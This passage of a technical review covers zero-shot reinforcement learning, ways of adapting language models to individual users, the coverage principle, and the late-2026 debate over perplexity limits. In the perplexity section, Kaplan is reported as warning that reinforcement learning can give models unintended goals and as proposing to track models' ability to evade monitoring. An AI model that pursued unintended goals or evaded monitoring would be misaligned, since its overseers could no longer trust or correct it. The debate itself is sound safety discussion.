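where $\lambda_i$ measures how much the achievable behaviours differ along direction $i$. If they differ by 1 in each of five directions and not at all in the rest, the average is 0.1 with 50 dimensions and 0.005 with 1,000. Nearly all policies then look equally good, and the agent learns little from comparing them.

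To fix this, they take short stretches of recorded movement, add up the discounted features of each, and use the direction of the total as a $z$ for training. On three simulated bodies and with several kinds of features, including forward-backward representations, this improved performance by 20% on average. With 1,000 dimensions, the usual method nearly failed on two of the three bodies, while the new one remained fairly stable. However, the agent gets little practice at behaviour that is possible but rare in the data, so users with unusual wishes benefit least.

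### Rewards that the features can't express

If a reward is not a weighted sum of the features, regression keeps only the part of it that is. Suppose the three rooms have a single feature, position, which is −1, 0 or 1, and the data cover each room equally. Policies A and B have discounted totals of −5 and 5, which is enough to serve anyone who wants to go left or right. A reward for the middle room has no correlation with position, so regression gives $z = 0$ and every action scores the same.

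Adding a feature for the middle room would solve this, but the developer would have to know in advance that someone would want it. Forward-backward training chooses features that predict where the agent goes. This is likely to work better than guessing, but with a limited number of features, some rewards will still lose detail.

A repair after training is possible because values add up. Sikchi and colleagues' other method, ReLA, splits the value of a policy into two parts:

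$$Q_r^{\pi_z} = \psi(s,a,z)^\top z_r + Q^{\pi_z}_{r-\varphi^\top z_r}.$$

The pretrained model supplies the first part. A small new network learns the second part, the value of whatever the features missed, from experience with the real reward. The new network has little to learn when the features nearly capture the reward. For the middle room, the first part is zero, so the new network has to learn everything.

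*Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018) shows that performance can still be bounded when a reward lies outside the span of the features, and that developers can use the rewards of training tasks as the features. Doing so helps most when later users want something similar to what earlier users wanted.

### Behaviour missing from the data

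A model trained on recordings also has to estimate the value of actions that nobody recorded. In *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Jeen (2024) found that forward-backward models overestimate the value of these actions for every task. In a simulated maze, the predicted values rose as the data became scarcer and less varied, even though the resulting policies received little reward.

Jeen's fix lowers the estimated value of actions missing from the data. In one test, he removed every leftward movement from a dataset and asked the agent to reach two goals. The ordinary model reached neither, even after a million training steps, because it kept overvaluing the missing movements. The conservative version combined the remaining movements and reached both.

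Uneven data cause a subtler problem. The formula for $z$ averages over recorded states, so a region with 1% of the data gets 1% of the weight, even if it contains everything the user wants. Asadulaev, Bobrin and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning*, correct for this by weighting each recorded state and action by how much more often the policy would visit it than the data did:

$$w_z(s,a) \approx (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}[F(s_0,a_0,z)]^\top B(s,a),$$

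where the average is over starting points. Policy A spends 60%, 30% and 10% of its discounted time in the three rooms. If 80%, 10% and 10% of the data come from those rooms, the weights are 0.75, 3 and 1. A reward for the middle room then averages $0.1 \times 3 = 0.3$ over the weighted data, which is its correct share under A. The method, called ZOL, uses these weights to estimate what each policy would earn and adjusts $z$ accordingly, without any new experience.

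ZOL averaged 627 on 16 simulated tasks, compared with 593 for the ordinary forward-backward model and 617 for LoLA, which needs to practise. ZOL beat the ordinary model on every task, but it had the highest score of all six methods on only five tasks and tied for the highest on a sixth. TD-JEPA, another recent method, scored much higher than ZOL at making a four-legged robot walk (600 against 411) and much lower at navigating a maze.

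On harder tasks with long mazes and objects to manipulate, the gain was small, with an average success rate of 47% compared with 45%. Both methods failed almost completely at arranging two cubes. Weighting can't help with behaviour that never appears in the data.

### When the environment changes

The successor measure depends on the environment as well as the policy. Suppose the door is on the left in half of the training layouts and on the right in the other half, and the robot can't see it. A forward-backward model averages over the two futures. *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics* (Bobrin, Zisman and colleagues, 2025) shows that the resulting policy can be poor in both layouts, even though both were in the training data.

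Belief-FB first has the robot move at random. A separate network condenses a short recording of this movement into a vector $h$ that describes the environment, and the forward network takes $h$ as input along with $z$. Rotation-FB also draws the vectors $z$ used in training from directions near $h$, so that policies for different environments interfere less with one another.

The table shows results for a simulated point moving through random mazes and for a four-legged "ant" walking in wind from different directions. Higher scores are better.

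| Method | Mazes, seen | Mazes, new | Wind, seen | Wind, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary forward-backward | 0.20 | 0.10 | 390 | 250 |
| Given the environment's label | 0.92 | 0.08 | 780 | 50 |
| Belief-FB | 0.76 | 0.45 | 680 | 550 |
| Rotation-FB | 0.88 | 0.55 | 740 | 640 |

A model that received a label for each training environment did best in those environments and worst in new ones, where the label meant nothing. A model that inferred the environment from experience did slightly worse in familiar environments but far better in new ones. Bobrin and colleagues warn that random movement may reveal too little in more complex environments. BFM-Zero uses a related idea without a separate phase. Its policy receives a history of recent sensor readings and actions, so it can respond to a slippery floor as it walks.

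### Goals that are not sums of rewards

Everything so far assumes that the user wants to maximise a total of rewards for individual states. Suppose instead that a user wants the robot to divide its time evenly between the two outer rooms, and a third policy, C, has discounted visits of (3.5, 3, 3.5). C is the best of the three for this user. But its visits are the average of A's and B's, so under any reward for being in particular rooms, its value is the average of theirs and cannot be higher than both.

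*Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (Bagatella, Rupf and colleagues, 2026) gives an even smaller example, with one state and two actions. The goal is to use both actions equally often. Any reward either favours one action or scores all policies equally, including one that always takes the first action. Ordinary forward-backward training tends to produce policies that always take the same action in a given state, so it may produce no good policy for this goal.

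Soft FB adds a bonus for randomness during training. In the one-state example, the agent then takes the first action with probability $\sigma(r_1 - r_2)$, the S-shaped curve that also describes people's choices between chatbot answers. The probability is 50% when the rewards are equal, and changing the difference between them can produce any probability between 0 and 1. For a new goal, the user draws many vectors $z$, estimates where each vector's policy would lead, and keeps the one that best satisfies the goal.

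In a simple test environment with seven kinds of goal, Soft FB averaged 0.89 and ordinary forward-backward learning averaged 0.68 when both used a separate generative model to estimate where policies lead. The two methods did equally well on ordinary rewards. Soft FB scored 0.90 against 0.37 when the goal was to explore as evenly as possible, and 0.65 against 0 on goals with a constraint, although its result on constrained goals varied widely between runs. Soft FB's average fell to 0.63 when the forward and backward networks estimated where policies lead, so much of its advantage depends on the extra model, which increases the computation needed for training.

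Researchers disagree about whether one scalar reward can express every goal, a question that underlies this work. Bagatella and colleagues cite Silver and colleagues (2021) for the speculation that rewards for states and actions are enough to produce any behaviour of interest, and Kumar and colleagues (2022) for the view that they are not. The three-room example supports the second view if rewards can depend only on the current room.

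A defender of scalar rewards can reply that the state is too small. If it also recorded how long the robot had spent in each room, a reward at the end of the run could depend on the balance, and the goal would again be an ordinary sum of rewards. This works for any goal about what happens during a run, but it can require much more exploration. Two counters from 0 to 10 multiply the number of states by up to 121, and the general bound for reward-free exploration grows with the square of the number of states.

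The reply fails for goals about the policy itself. Suppose a security robot should be unpredictable. One robot tosses a coin each night and tonight goes left, while another always goes left. Tonight's runs are identical, so any reward computed from the run is the same for both. The developer could instead add a burglar who learns the robot's habits, and reward the robot when nothing is stolen. Being unpredictable would then increase the robot's reward without being rewarded directly, but the developer would need to model the burglar, and the environment would no longer follow fixed rules that the agent can learn before it has a policy.

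## Language models trained once and adapted

Like the robots trained before anyone specifies a reward, a language model does most of its training before anyone knows what its users will ask. During this training, it learns to predict text. Users can then change its behaviour by writing to it, and developers have several stronger methods for when that isn't enough.

### Why predicting text serves many users

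A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it gives a probability to every possible next token. The first stage of training, pretraining, minimises the log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. For a text $y$ of $H$ tokens that follows a context $x$, the losses add up to

$$-\sum_{h=1}^{H} \log \pi(y_h \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{h-1}) = -\log \pi(y \mid x),$$

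because the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A model that predicts one token at a time therefore learns a probability distribution over whole texts.

Language models are pretrained with log loss, which is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a model minimizes its expected loss by assigning the true probabilities. Suppose 70% of writers continue a sentence with one word and 30% with another. A model that assigns these probabilities has an expected loss of 0.61, while a model that assigns 99% to the majority's word and 1% to the minority's has an expected loss of 1.39. Pretraining therefore preserves the minority's word.

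The probabilities also depend on the context, which often reveals what kind of writer produced the text. Suppose a fifth of the letters in the training data are formal, and half of the formal letters open with "Dear Sir", compared with 1% of the others. After that opening, the probability that the letter is formal is

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.5}{0.2 \times 0.5 + 0.8 \times 0.01} \approx 93\%.$$

The model has to continue formally in about 93% of these cases to keep its loss low. A user who opens a letter formally will therefore usually get a formal continuation, even though nobody labelled the writers or trained a separate model for formal letters.

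In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) argues that modern AI techniques mostly use what a model learns from this one process, which Pachocki describes as training a compressor. A token to which the model assigns probability $p$ takes about $-\log_2 p$ bits to store, so a better predictor can store the same text in fewer bits.

A language model uses one set of probabilities to serve many users, as an omnipredictor does, but next-token training doesn't provide the omniprediction guarantee. Minimising a proper loss isn't enough when the set of models is limited. Logistic regression also minimises the log loss, and in the two-feature example it gave the same score to a patient who needed treatment and one who didn't.

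A language model also predicts something other than the outcome most users care about. The hospital's predictor estimates whether a patient will have a cardiac event, while a language model estimates what someone would write about the patient. If 70% of the pages that answer a question repeat a myth, a perfect next-token predictor repeats the myth 70% of the time, and its probabilities alone don't show which answer is true.

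Post-processing is also harder for language models. A doctor deciding whether to treat a patient only has to compare two expected losses, but someone who wants a good summary would have to compare every possible summary, using a loss they have probably never written down. Adapting a language model therefore usually means giving it more information about what the user wants.

### From a prompt to new weights

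The table lists the main methods, roughly from cheapest to most expensive.

| Method | What changes | What it needs | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt or standing instructions | The context | A description of what the user wants | Anyone |
| Examples in the prompt | The context | A few worked cases or judgements | Anyone, up to the limit on prompt length |
| Reward weights chosen at use | Which answer the user gets | A shared reward model and a handful of comparisons | Developers who can generate and score several answers |
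| Small added matrices (LoRA) | A small addition to the weights | A set of example answers or comparisons, and training hardware | Anyone with the weights, or customers of a provider that offers the service |
| Full fine-tuning | All the weights | Similar data, usually more of it, and much more memory | Mostly organisations with the weights and large computers |

Standing instructions are text that the software places before every conversation, such as "answer briefly and skip the compliments". They need no training data, but the user has to know what they want and be able to say it. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) tested instructions that people had written for themselves in PRISM, a dataset of preferences from about 1,500 people. Answers that followed a person's instructions won 61.9% of comparisons with answers that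 ignored them. A language model judged the comparisons, so the figure is an estimate of what these people would have preferred, but it suggests that a user's own description leaves a lot out.

People may leave things out because they haven't yet worked out what they want. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) cite psychological research showing that people often form preferences only when they consider concrete cases. Their system shows a person several examples of an agent's behaviour and asks for comments. A language model then guesses which features the person is paying attention to and suggests others, and the person replies. The whole conversation becomes the prompt for a second language model, which judges new cases on that person's behalf.

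Blair and colleagues tried a system that uses reflective conversation with 21 people who judged whether an agent picking apples among other agents' orchards behaved respectfully, and with nine who decided what a driverless car should do in a moral dilemma. The system's judgements were 9% to 12% more accurate than those of a similar system without the conversation. All 30 participants came from one university, and the system used GPT-3.5, which is now an old model.

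Adding more examples to a prompt doesn't always help. Shenfeld and colleagues compared a method that puts a user's past choices in the prompt with their own method, which fits numerical weights to those choices. The prompting method scored 78% after 5 choices and 80% after both 10 and 20, while their own method scored 77%, 83% and 85%.

Weights like these can steer a model when it is used. In the simplest version, best-of-N sampling, the model writes $N$ answers, a reward model scores each on several features, and the user's weights determine which answer is chosen. Suppose three answers have the following scores.

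| Draft | Brevity | Warmth | Total with weights (1, 0.2) | Total with weights (0.2, 1) | Total with weights (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 | 0.1 | **0.92** | 0.28 | 1.0 |
| Second | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.62 | 0.70 | **1.1** |
| Third | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.28 | **0.92** | 1.0 |

Different weights select different drafts without changing the model. A robot with successor features uses the same arithmetic to choose between its policies. The main drawbacks are the need to generate extra drafts and the need for a reward model to score them.

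LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, changes the model itself but only slightly. A language model consists mostly of large matrices of weights. LoRA leaves each original matrix $W$ fixed and adds the product of two thin ones:

$$W' = W + BA, \qquad W \in \mathbb{R}^{d \times k},\; B \in \mathbb{R}^{d \times r},\; A \in \mathbb{R}^{r \times k}.$$

Training adjusts only the thin matrices $A$ and $B$, which together contain $r(d+k)$ numbers. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has 16.8 million weights. With $r = 8$, $A$ and $B$ together have 65,536 numbers, 0.4% as many. In a model with 7 billion weights and 32 layers, adapting four such matrices in every layer adds 8.4 million numbers. At two bytes each, they take up 17 megabytes, compared with 14 gigabytes for a full copy of the model. A company could store versions for a thousand customers in little more space than one extra copy of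 the model.

Because $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices, adding $BA$ to a weight matrix can change its output in only $r$ directions. That may be enough for learning a house style but too few for learning an unfamiliar language.

Full fine-tuning has no such limit, but every customer needs a complete copy of the model. Training also requires storing extra numbers for each weight. Adjusting every weight can damage abilities the user wanted to keep, as happened to the simulated humanoid that lost its skills within a few steps.

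### A reward for each person

*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives the example of one user who prefers formal answers and another who prefers casual ones. A shared reward can't satisfy both. A separate reward model for each user could, but Shenfeld and colleagues note that training a reward model typically takes thousands of comparisons, and few people would answer that many questions about their taste.

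Their compromise is to assume that people care about the same few features and differ in how much weight they give each one. User $i$'s reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$ is

$$r_i(x,y) = \sum_{j=1}^{J} \lambda_i^j\, \phi^j(x,y),$$

where the features $\phi^j$ are shared and the weights $\lambda_i^j$ belong to the user. The probability that the user prefers one answer to another follows the Bradley-Terry model, with this personal reward in place of the common one.

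Training uses a table with a row for each user, a column for each pair of answers and a 1 or 0 for each choice. Nobody names the features in advance. A standard matrix method finds a few patterns that account for most of the table. Starting from these patterns, training adjusts the features and weights together to make the recorded choices as likely as possible. Without this starting point, the results varied widely from run to run.

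For a new user, the features stay fixed and only the $J$ weights are unknown, so fitting them is an ordinary logistic regression. The system can also choose its questions. If a user has picked the shorter response five times, another question about length would reveal little, so the system selects a question about a feature whose weight is less certain. Choosing questions this way took 15 questions to reach the accuracy that random questions reached with more than 40. With 40 answers per user, using more than six features brought little benefit.

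In a test of the method with 28 volunteers, each volunteer compared 15 pairs of answers so that the system could learn their weights, then judged 15 more pairs without knowing that the purpose had changed. Each of the later pairs contained GPT-4o's default answer and a version adapted to the volunteer. The adapted version won 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 57% to 77%. On the PRISM data, with a language model as judge, the method won 76.7% of comparisons after 5 answers from a user and 80.2% after 10, compared with 61.9% for people's own instructions.

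These numbers probably overstate how well the method would do on real tastes. The features in the volunteer study came from simulated users, each with two traits such as a liking for short or formal answers. In PRISM, different people judged too few of the same prompts, so the researchers had to fill the gaps with synthetic judgements. The volunteer study also doesn't separate the effect of personal weights from the effect of revising the answer. A comparison with answers adapted to a different volunteer would separate the two.

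Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, calls the evidence for personalisation mixed and cites work by Rezk and colleagues in which methods without it often did as well or better.

Developers can also group similar users and fit one reward model to each group. Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026), in *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, did this with 21 people who had compared summaries of Reddit posts. The reward models for two groups picked the preferred summary 53.2% and 52.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for a single model for everyone. Guessing would give 50%, so none of these models predicted preferences much better than chance, and the study can't show whether grouping is worthwhile.

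Grouping users has a practical advantage where every version of a system needs testing. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, give the example of powered exoskeletons, which American regulators treat as medical devices that require software validation and clinical evaluation. A manufacturer could test five ways of walking but not a separate one for every patient. In simulations with few and unreliable judgements per user, group policies served users better than a single shared policy, and also better than individual policies, because each individual policy had so little data to learn from.

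### How different the users have to be

The quality of shared features is limited by the range of people who supplied the comparisons. Suppose answers differ in brevity and formality, and every user in the training data gives the two equal weight. Their choices then depend only on the sum of the two features, so the system could not learn to distinguish a brief, casual answer from a long, formal one. A model that swapped the two features would fit the data equally well. If the next user likes brevity and dislikes formality, more comparisons from the original users would not help the system serve that user.

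One more kind of user would be enough to separate brevity from formality. If some people care only about brevity, their choices reveal that feature, and subtracting it from the total gives formality. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, state the general condition that users' weight vectors must span the whole space of features. With six features, that takes at least six users with linearly independent weight vectors.

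Kang shows that the weight vectors only need to cover the directions that can change which answer is best for some user. If formality never affects anyone's first choice, the system doesn't have to learn it. Kang proves that this condition is necessary and sufficient for the fastest possible learning. When it holds, a simple method that always acts on its current best estimate has a bounded total shortfall, however many questions users ask. Otherwise, the total shortfall of every method in a broad class grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of questions.

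When the condition holds, the number of recorded comparisons a developer needs grows with $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the remaining error. Reducing the error from 0.1 to 0.001 then takes about three times as much data. It would take a hundred times as much if the number grew with $1/\varepsilon$.

The proof assumes that everyone's reward is a weighted sum of the shared features and that each user's best answer is clearly better than the second best, but many real comparisons are close. The proof also covers only a fixed set of users, so it gives no guarantee for a newcomer who cares about something that no earlier user cared about. A developer who recruits only university students may have this problem, and collecting more comparisons from the same sort of people would not fix it.

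### Whether a lower loss means a more useful model

All these methods start from a pretrained model, which developers usually judge by its log loss on text it hasn't seen. Two studies from 2025 show that a model with a lower loss can be worse after adaptation.

In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) took published versions of OLMo-1B, a model with about a billion weights, from different points in its training and fine-tuned each on the same examples of helpful conversation. Before fine-tuning, the versions trained on more text were always better. Afterward, the version trained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower than the version trained on 2.3 trillion on a test of following instructions, and about 2% lower on a test of reasoning. Overall, it was no better than a version trained on half as much text.

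To find the cause, the researchers added random noise of a fixed size to the weights of much smaller models. The longer a model had trained, the more the noise worsened its predictions. Fine-tuning, which also changes the weights, produced the same pattern. Smaller steps during fine-tuning protect the model's old abilities, but it then learns less of the new task.

The effect is modest, and Springer and colleagues didn't find it in 7-billion-weight models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. Those models were trained on about 430 tokens per weight, compared with about 3,000 for the small one, so they may not have trained long enough to show the effect. The researchers leave that question open.

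The second study concerns users who generate many answers and keep the best. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, show that for these users the important quantity is the coverage profile:

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N = \Pr_{y \sim \pi_D}\!\left[\frac{\pi_D(y \mid x)}{\hat\pi(y \mid x)} \ge N\right].$$

Here $\pi_D$ is the distribution of the training text and $\hat\pi$ is the model. The profile is the share of texts that the model makes at least $N$ times rarer than they are under $\pi_D$, so lower is better. The log loss depends on the average logarithm of the same ratio, which can be small even if the model makes a few texts far too rare.

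Suppose there are 100 equally common kinds of question, each with one right answer that the training text always gives. Model A assigns the right answer a probability of 1/8 on every question. Model B assigns it a probability of 99% on 95 kinds and one in a million on the other five.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average log loss | 2.08 | 0.70 |
| Right on the first attempt | 12.5% | 94% |
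| Right at least once in 50 attempts | 99.9% | 95% |
| $\mathrm{Cov}_{50}$ | 0% | 5% |

Model B has a much lower loss and is better for anyone who reads only the first answer, but Model A is better for a programmer who can generate 50 solutions and test them all. A user who asks only the five neglected kinds of question would get almost nothing from B, whether they read one answer or generate 50.

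Chen and colleagues found that in small models trained on a graph reasoning task, log loss kept improving during training while coverage sometimes got worse. For large $N$, coverage predicted success better than log loss did.

Chen and colleagues' theory supports next-token prediction as a training objective more than it supports the loss as a measure of a model. Suppose an event occurs once in 1,000 cases and the training data contain 100 cases. There is a 90% chance that the event never appears in the data, and then the best-fitting model gives it a probability of zero. The expected log loss on new cases is then infinite, even though the model covers all but one case in a thousand. Chen and colleagues prove that training on the log loss improves coverage faster than it improves the loss itself. They recommend choosing between versions of a model with a tournament designed to detect poor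 coverage, instead of picking the version with the lowest loss.

The result holds only if the training text already contains good answers to the user's task reasonably often, because a model that imitates the text perfectly will give good answers only as often as the text does.

### Perplexity as a common yardstick

In November 2026, log loss became part of a debate about safety when Pachocki proposed using perplexity to compare models from different companies. Perplexity is the exponential of the average log loss per token, so a perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as in a choice between two equally likely tokens.

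According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI reported a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. With natural logarithms, these are perplexities of 2.7, 2.5 and 2.1. OpenAI tested all 13 models on the same data, taken from its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has since fallen about seven times faster.

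Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between about 0.68 and 0.70. He proposes that developers agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour better. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that on 30 November OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for agreed limits of this kind, with safeguards required before each step up.

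Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's loss curve and called the measure an excellent research tool, for example to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he listed three drawbacks to using it as a limit.

First, the loss does not measure anything a model learns in later training. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, gives the figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but Anthropic scores their overall capability at 127 and 142.5 respectively. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but also a lower score, 137 against 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of o3's lead over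 GPT-4o to reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks for a reward.

Kaplan's second objection is that a company could easily worsen a model's loss on purpose without making the model weaker. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) make the same point in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* by noting that a very capable model could do without the letter Z. Suppose one token in a thousand contains a Z and the model gives each of them a probability of $e^{-100}$. Those tokens alone would add about 0.1 to the average loss, cancelling more than four years of progress at the pre-2026 rate, though few users would mind the missing letter.

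The third objection is that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to give models unintended goals. He says that Anthropic has thousands of training environments for this stage, and that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

Losses are also hard to compare between companies because their models divide text into tokens differently. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI does. If two models each predict a word with a total loss of 1.2, the loss per token is 1.2 for a model that treats the word as one token and 0.6 for a model that splits it into two. Measuring the loss per character would remove this difference, but the companies would also need to use the same test text.

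Pachocki acknowledged several of these problems. Larsen and colleagues list four caveats he gave, including the difficulty of comparing companies and the progress made outside pretraining. They think a perplexity limit would be useful but that other ways of slowing development would be better. Kaplan suggests also tracking a model's capabilities once its training is complete, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research.

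The scores for GPT-4o, o1 and o3 show how much later training can add to models with nearly equal losses. Someone choosing a model to adapt can use loss as a reasonable guide to the quality of the starting point across generations of models, but not to rank finished products. Capability scores are also averages, so a model that scores 149 may still be worse than one that scores 137 for a particular user, such as someone who wants warmer conversation.

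### How later training narrows the answers

Pretraining preserves minority answers, but later training can remove most of them. In the earlier example of short and long summaries, preference training with a weak penalty ($\lambda = 0.1$) raised the odds of a short summary from even to about 58 to 1.

This also makes a prompt less effective. Suppose a phrase such as "with some background" multiplies the odds of a long summary over a short one by 20. In the original model, the phrase raises the share of long summaries from 50% to 95%. If it has the same effect on the odds after preference training, it raises the share from under 2% to 26%.

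Chatbots usually give a long summary when a user plainly asks for one, because the people who compare answers see the request and prefer the answer that follows it, so training favours long summaries for that prompt. Users are less likely to get what they want when they only hint at it, or when similar wishes rarely appeared in the comparisons.

Generating more answers can recover some of the variety, because this kind of preference training never reduces an answer's probability to exactly zero. Personal reward weights can select only from the answers the model produces, so a user who wanted a long summary would have to keep generating until one appeared. That would take about 59 attempts on average, or more than 3,000 if the penalty were half as strong.

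Preference training doesn't remove all variety from real models' answers. GPT-4o had already received this training, but its answers still varied enough for Shenfeld and colleagues to adapt them to their volunteers. Their study doesn't show whether rarer kinds of answer remained, because its features covered only a few common traits.

Fine-tuning for one purpose can narrow a model's abilities as well as its style. When Springer and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo-1B to answer questions about images, longer pretraining kept improving its scores on images, but the model lost more of its knowledge of other subjects. On a test of everyday physical reasoning, the loss was large enough that the model scored lower with longer pretraining than with less.

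An organisation with access to the original pretrained weights can avoid some of this by starting from them and adding its own LoRA matrices, but it then has to teach the model to follow instructions again. Most people who use a chatbot can only prompt the version the company has already trained on other people's preferences.

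## The case for training once, premise by premise

The case for training one model and adapting it many times is mainly economic. A developer pays for one large training run and spreads the cost over everyone who uses the result. The argument has five premises:

1. Developers don't know at training time what users will need, or the needs change afterwards.
2. The users' tasks have enough in common for shared training to help.
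3. Adapting the model to a task costs little and loses little quality.
4. The needs that matter lie within the range that adaptation can reach.
5. Sharing a model does no harm that outweighs the gain.

### Needs that nobody knows yet

A chatbot company can't list its users' tasks in advance. A retailer may have only one task, but the wholesale price that determines the best amount to order changes every day. Both have reason to want a model they can use for purposes nobody specified during training. Methods with proven guarantees only partly meet this need, since Balakrishnan and colleagues require the developer to list all the losses and groups before training a panpredictor.

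An illustrative sum shows how many tasks it takes to justify a shared model. Suppose shared training costs 10 million, each adaptation costs 1,000 and each bespoke model costs 50,000. For $n$ tasks, sharing is cheaper when

$$10{,}000{,}000 + 1{,}000\,n < 50{,}000\,n, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n > \frac{10{,}000{,}000}{49{,}000} \approx 204.1.$$

| Tasks | Shared model with adaptations | Bespoke models |
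|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10,050,000 | 2,500,000 |
| 204 | 10,204,000 | 10,200,000 |
| 205 | 10,205,000 | 10,250,000 |
| 500 | 10,500,000 | 25,000,000 |

Sharing becomes worthwhile at 205 tasks. When a user's needs change, each new version counts as another task, so 41 users who each need five versions over the model's lifetime are enough to reach that number.

However, uncertainty about the number of tasks is a reason for caution, because a developer must pay for shared training at the start but can build bespoke models one at a time as customers appear. With 50 tasks, the shared model costs 7.55 million more than bespoke models, and with 500 it costs 14.5 million less. If these are the two possible outcomes, sharing has the lower expected cost only when the chance of 500 tasks is above about 34%.

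The case for training once also depends less on this premise than it seems to. A developer who knew all 500 tasks in advance would still save money by sharing one training run across them, as long as the tasks had enough in common and adapting the model to each one stayed cheap.

### What the tasks have in common

Suppose a hospital ward wants to estimate the average length of its patients' stays, which vary with a standard deviation of one day. With 100 past patients, the ward's own average has an expected squared error of $1/100 = 0.01$. Fifty other wards with 100 patients each can supply a pooled average. If the true average in those wards differs from this ward's by $d$ days, the pooled figure has an expected squared error of

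$$d^2 + \frac{1}{5{,}000}.$$

The pooled figure is better if $d$ is less than about 0.1. If the ward had 10,000 patients, its own figure would have an error of 0.0001, and the pooled figure couldn't match that even if all the wards were identical. Shared training therefore helps most when a task has little data and resembles the others.

Adaptation can do better than either extreme. When $d$ is 0.1, the ward's own average and the pooled average each have an error of about 0.01. The midpoint between them has an error of about 0.005, because the ward's data move the pooled figure towards the right answer and the pooled data reduce the noise.

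Language tasks share a lot of structure, since most words mean roughly the same thing in a legal letter and a school essay. Tables share less, since the third column may be blood pressure in one and monthly rent in another. A model trained on many tables can't carry over what it learned about that column, so success with text is weak evidence that one model can serve every user with a spreadsheet.

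Tasks can also get in each other's way during training, which researchers call interference or negative transfer. The gradient $g_A$ of task A's loss records how fast that loss rises with each of the model's parameters. A small step of size $\eta$ against this gradient lowers A's loss and changes task B's loss by about

$$-\eta\, g_A \cdot g_B.$$

Suppose $g_A = (3, 1)$ and $\eta = 0.01$. If $g_B = (1, 2)$, the dot product of the gradients is 5, and a gradient step on A's loss also lowers B's loss by 0.05. If $g_B = (-2, 1)$, the dot product is −5, and the same step raises B's loss by 0.05.

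Training on the sum of the two losses follows the sum of the gradients, which in the second case is $(1, 2)$. A step of the same size then lowers A's loss by 0.05, half as much as a step on A's loss alone, and leaves B's loss unchanged. A step on B's loss alone would have lowered it by 0.05. The total loss still falls, so a developer who watches only the total would see progress and miss that B isn't improving.

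A larger model that can recognise which task it faces may avoid interference by using different parameters for different tasks. Small added matrices, such as those in LoRA, also keep one customer's fine-tuning from overwriting another's, because the original weights stay fixed, but they can't undo interference from the first training run. Interference may be why Meta's multilingual speech system MMS did so much worse than an earlier system on one English accent, but the two systems differed in too many ways to be sure.

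### General models against specialists

Researchers have often compared general and specialised language models directly in medicine, and in 2025 the general ones usually scored higher. *PsychiatryBench* (2025) tested 15 leading models on psychiatric tasks, and several general models from the leading developers scored markedly higher than the best medical model. *BRIDGE* (2025), a benchmark built from real clinical text, found that most medical models did worse than their general counterparts.

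*BRIDGE* attributes this partly to the age of the general models that developers had trained further to make many of the medical ones. The comparison was therefore often between an older model with medical training and a newer one without it. To find out whether medical training helps, one would have to compare two copies of the same model, only one of which had the extra training. The medical training data also matched the task poorly, since they came mainly from research literature and the test used clinical text.

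For someone choosing a model, the age of the base model that a specialised model was built from matters as much as the reason for the gap. A specialised model needs rebuilding whenever better general models arrive, which adds to its cost in the calculation above.

Specialised training can make up for a model's smaller size. *From Small to Large* (2026) tested 14 models on 3,076 medical questions. MedGemma 4B, a medical model with about 4 billion weights, was the smallest in its group but beat three of the five small models from other providers. The 27-billion-weight version beat two larger general models, Llama 4 and Mistral Large 3. A hospital that has to run a model on its own computers might reasonably choose the specialised model, even if a much larger general model would score higher.

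The clearest win for a specialised system comes from *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026). The study used 620 questions that doctors had put to OpenEvidence, a specialised clinical tool. For questions in their own specialty, 149 practising doctors compared answers from OpenEvidence and three general models without knowing which system had written which.

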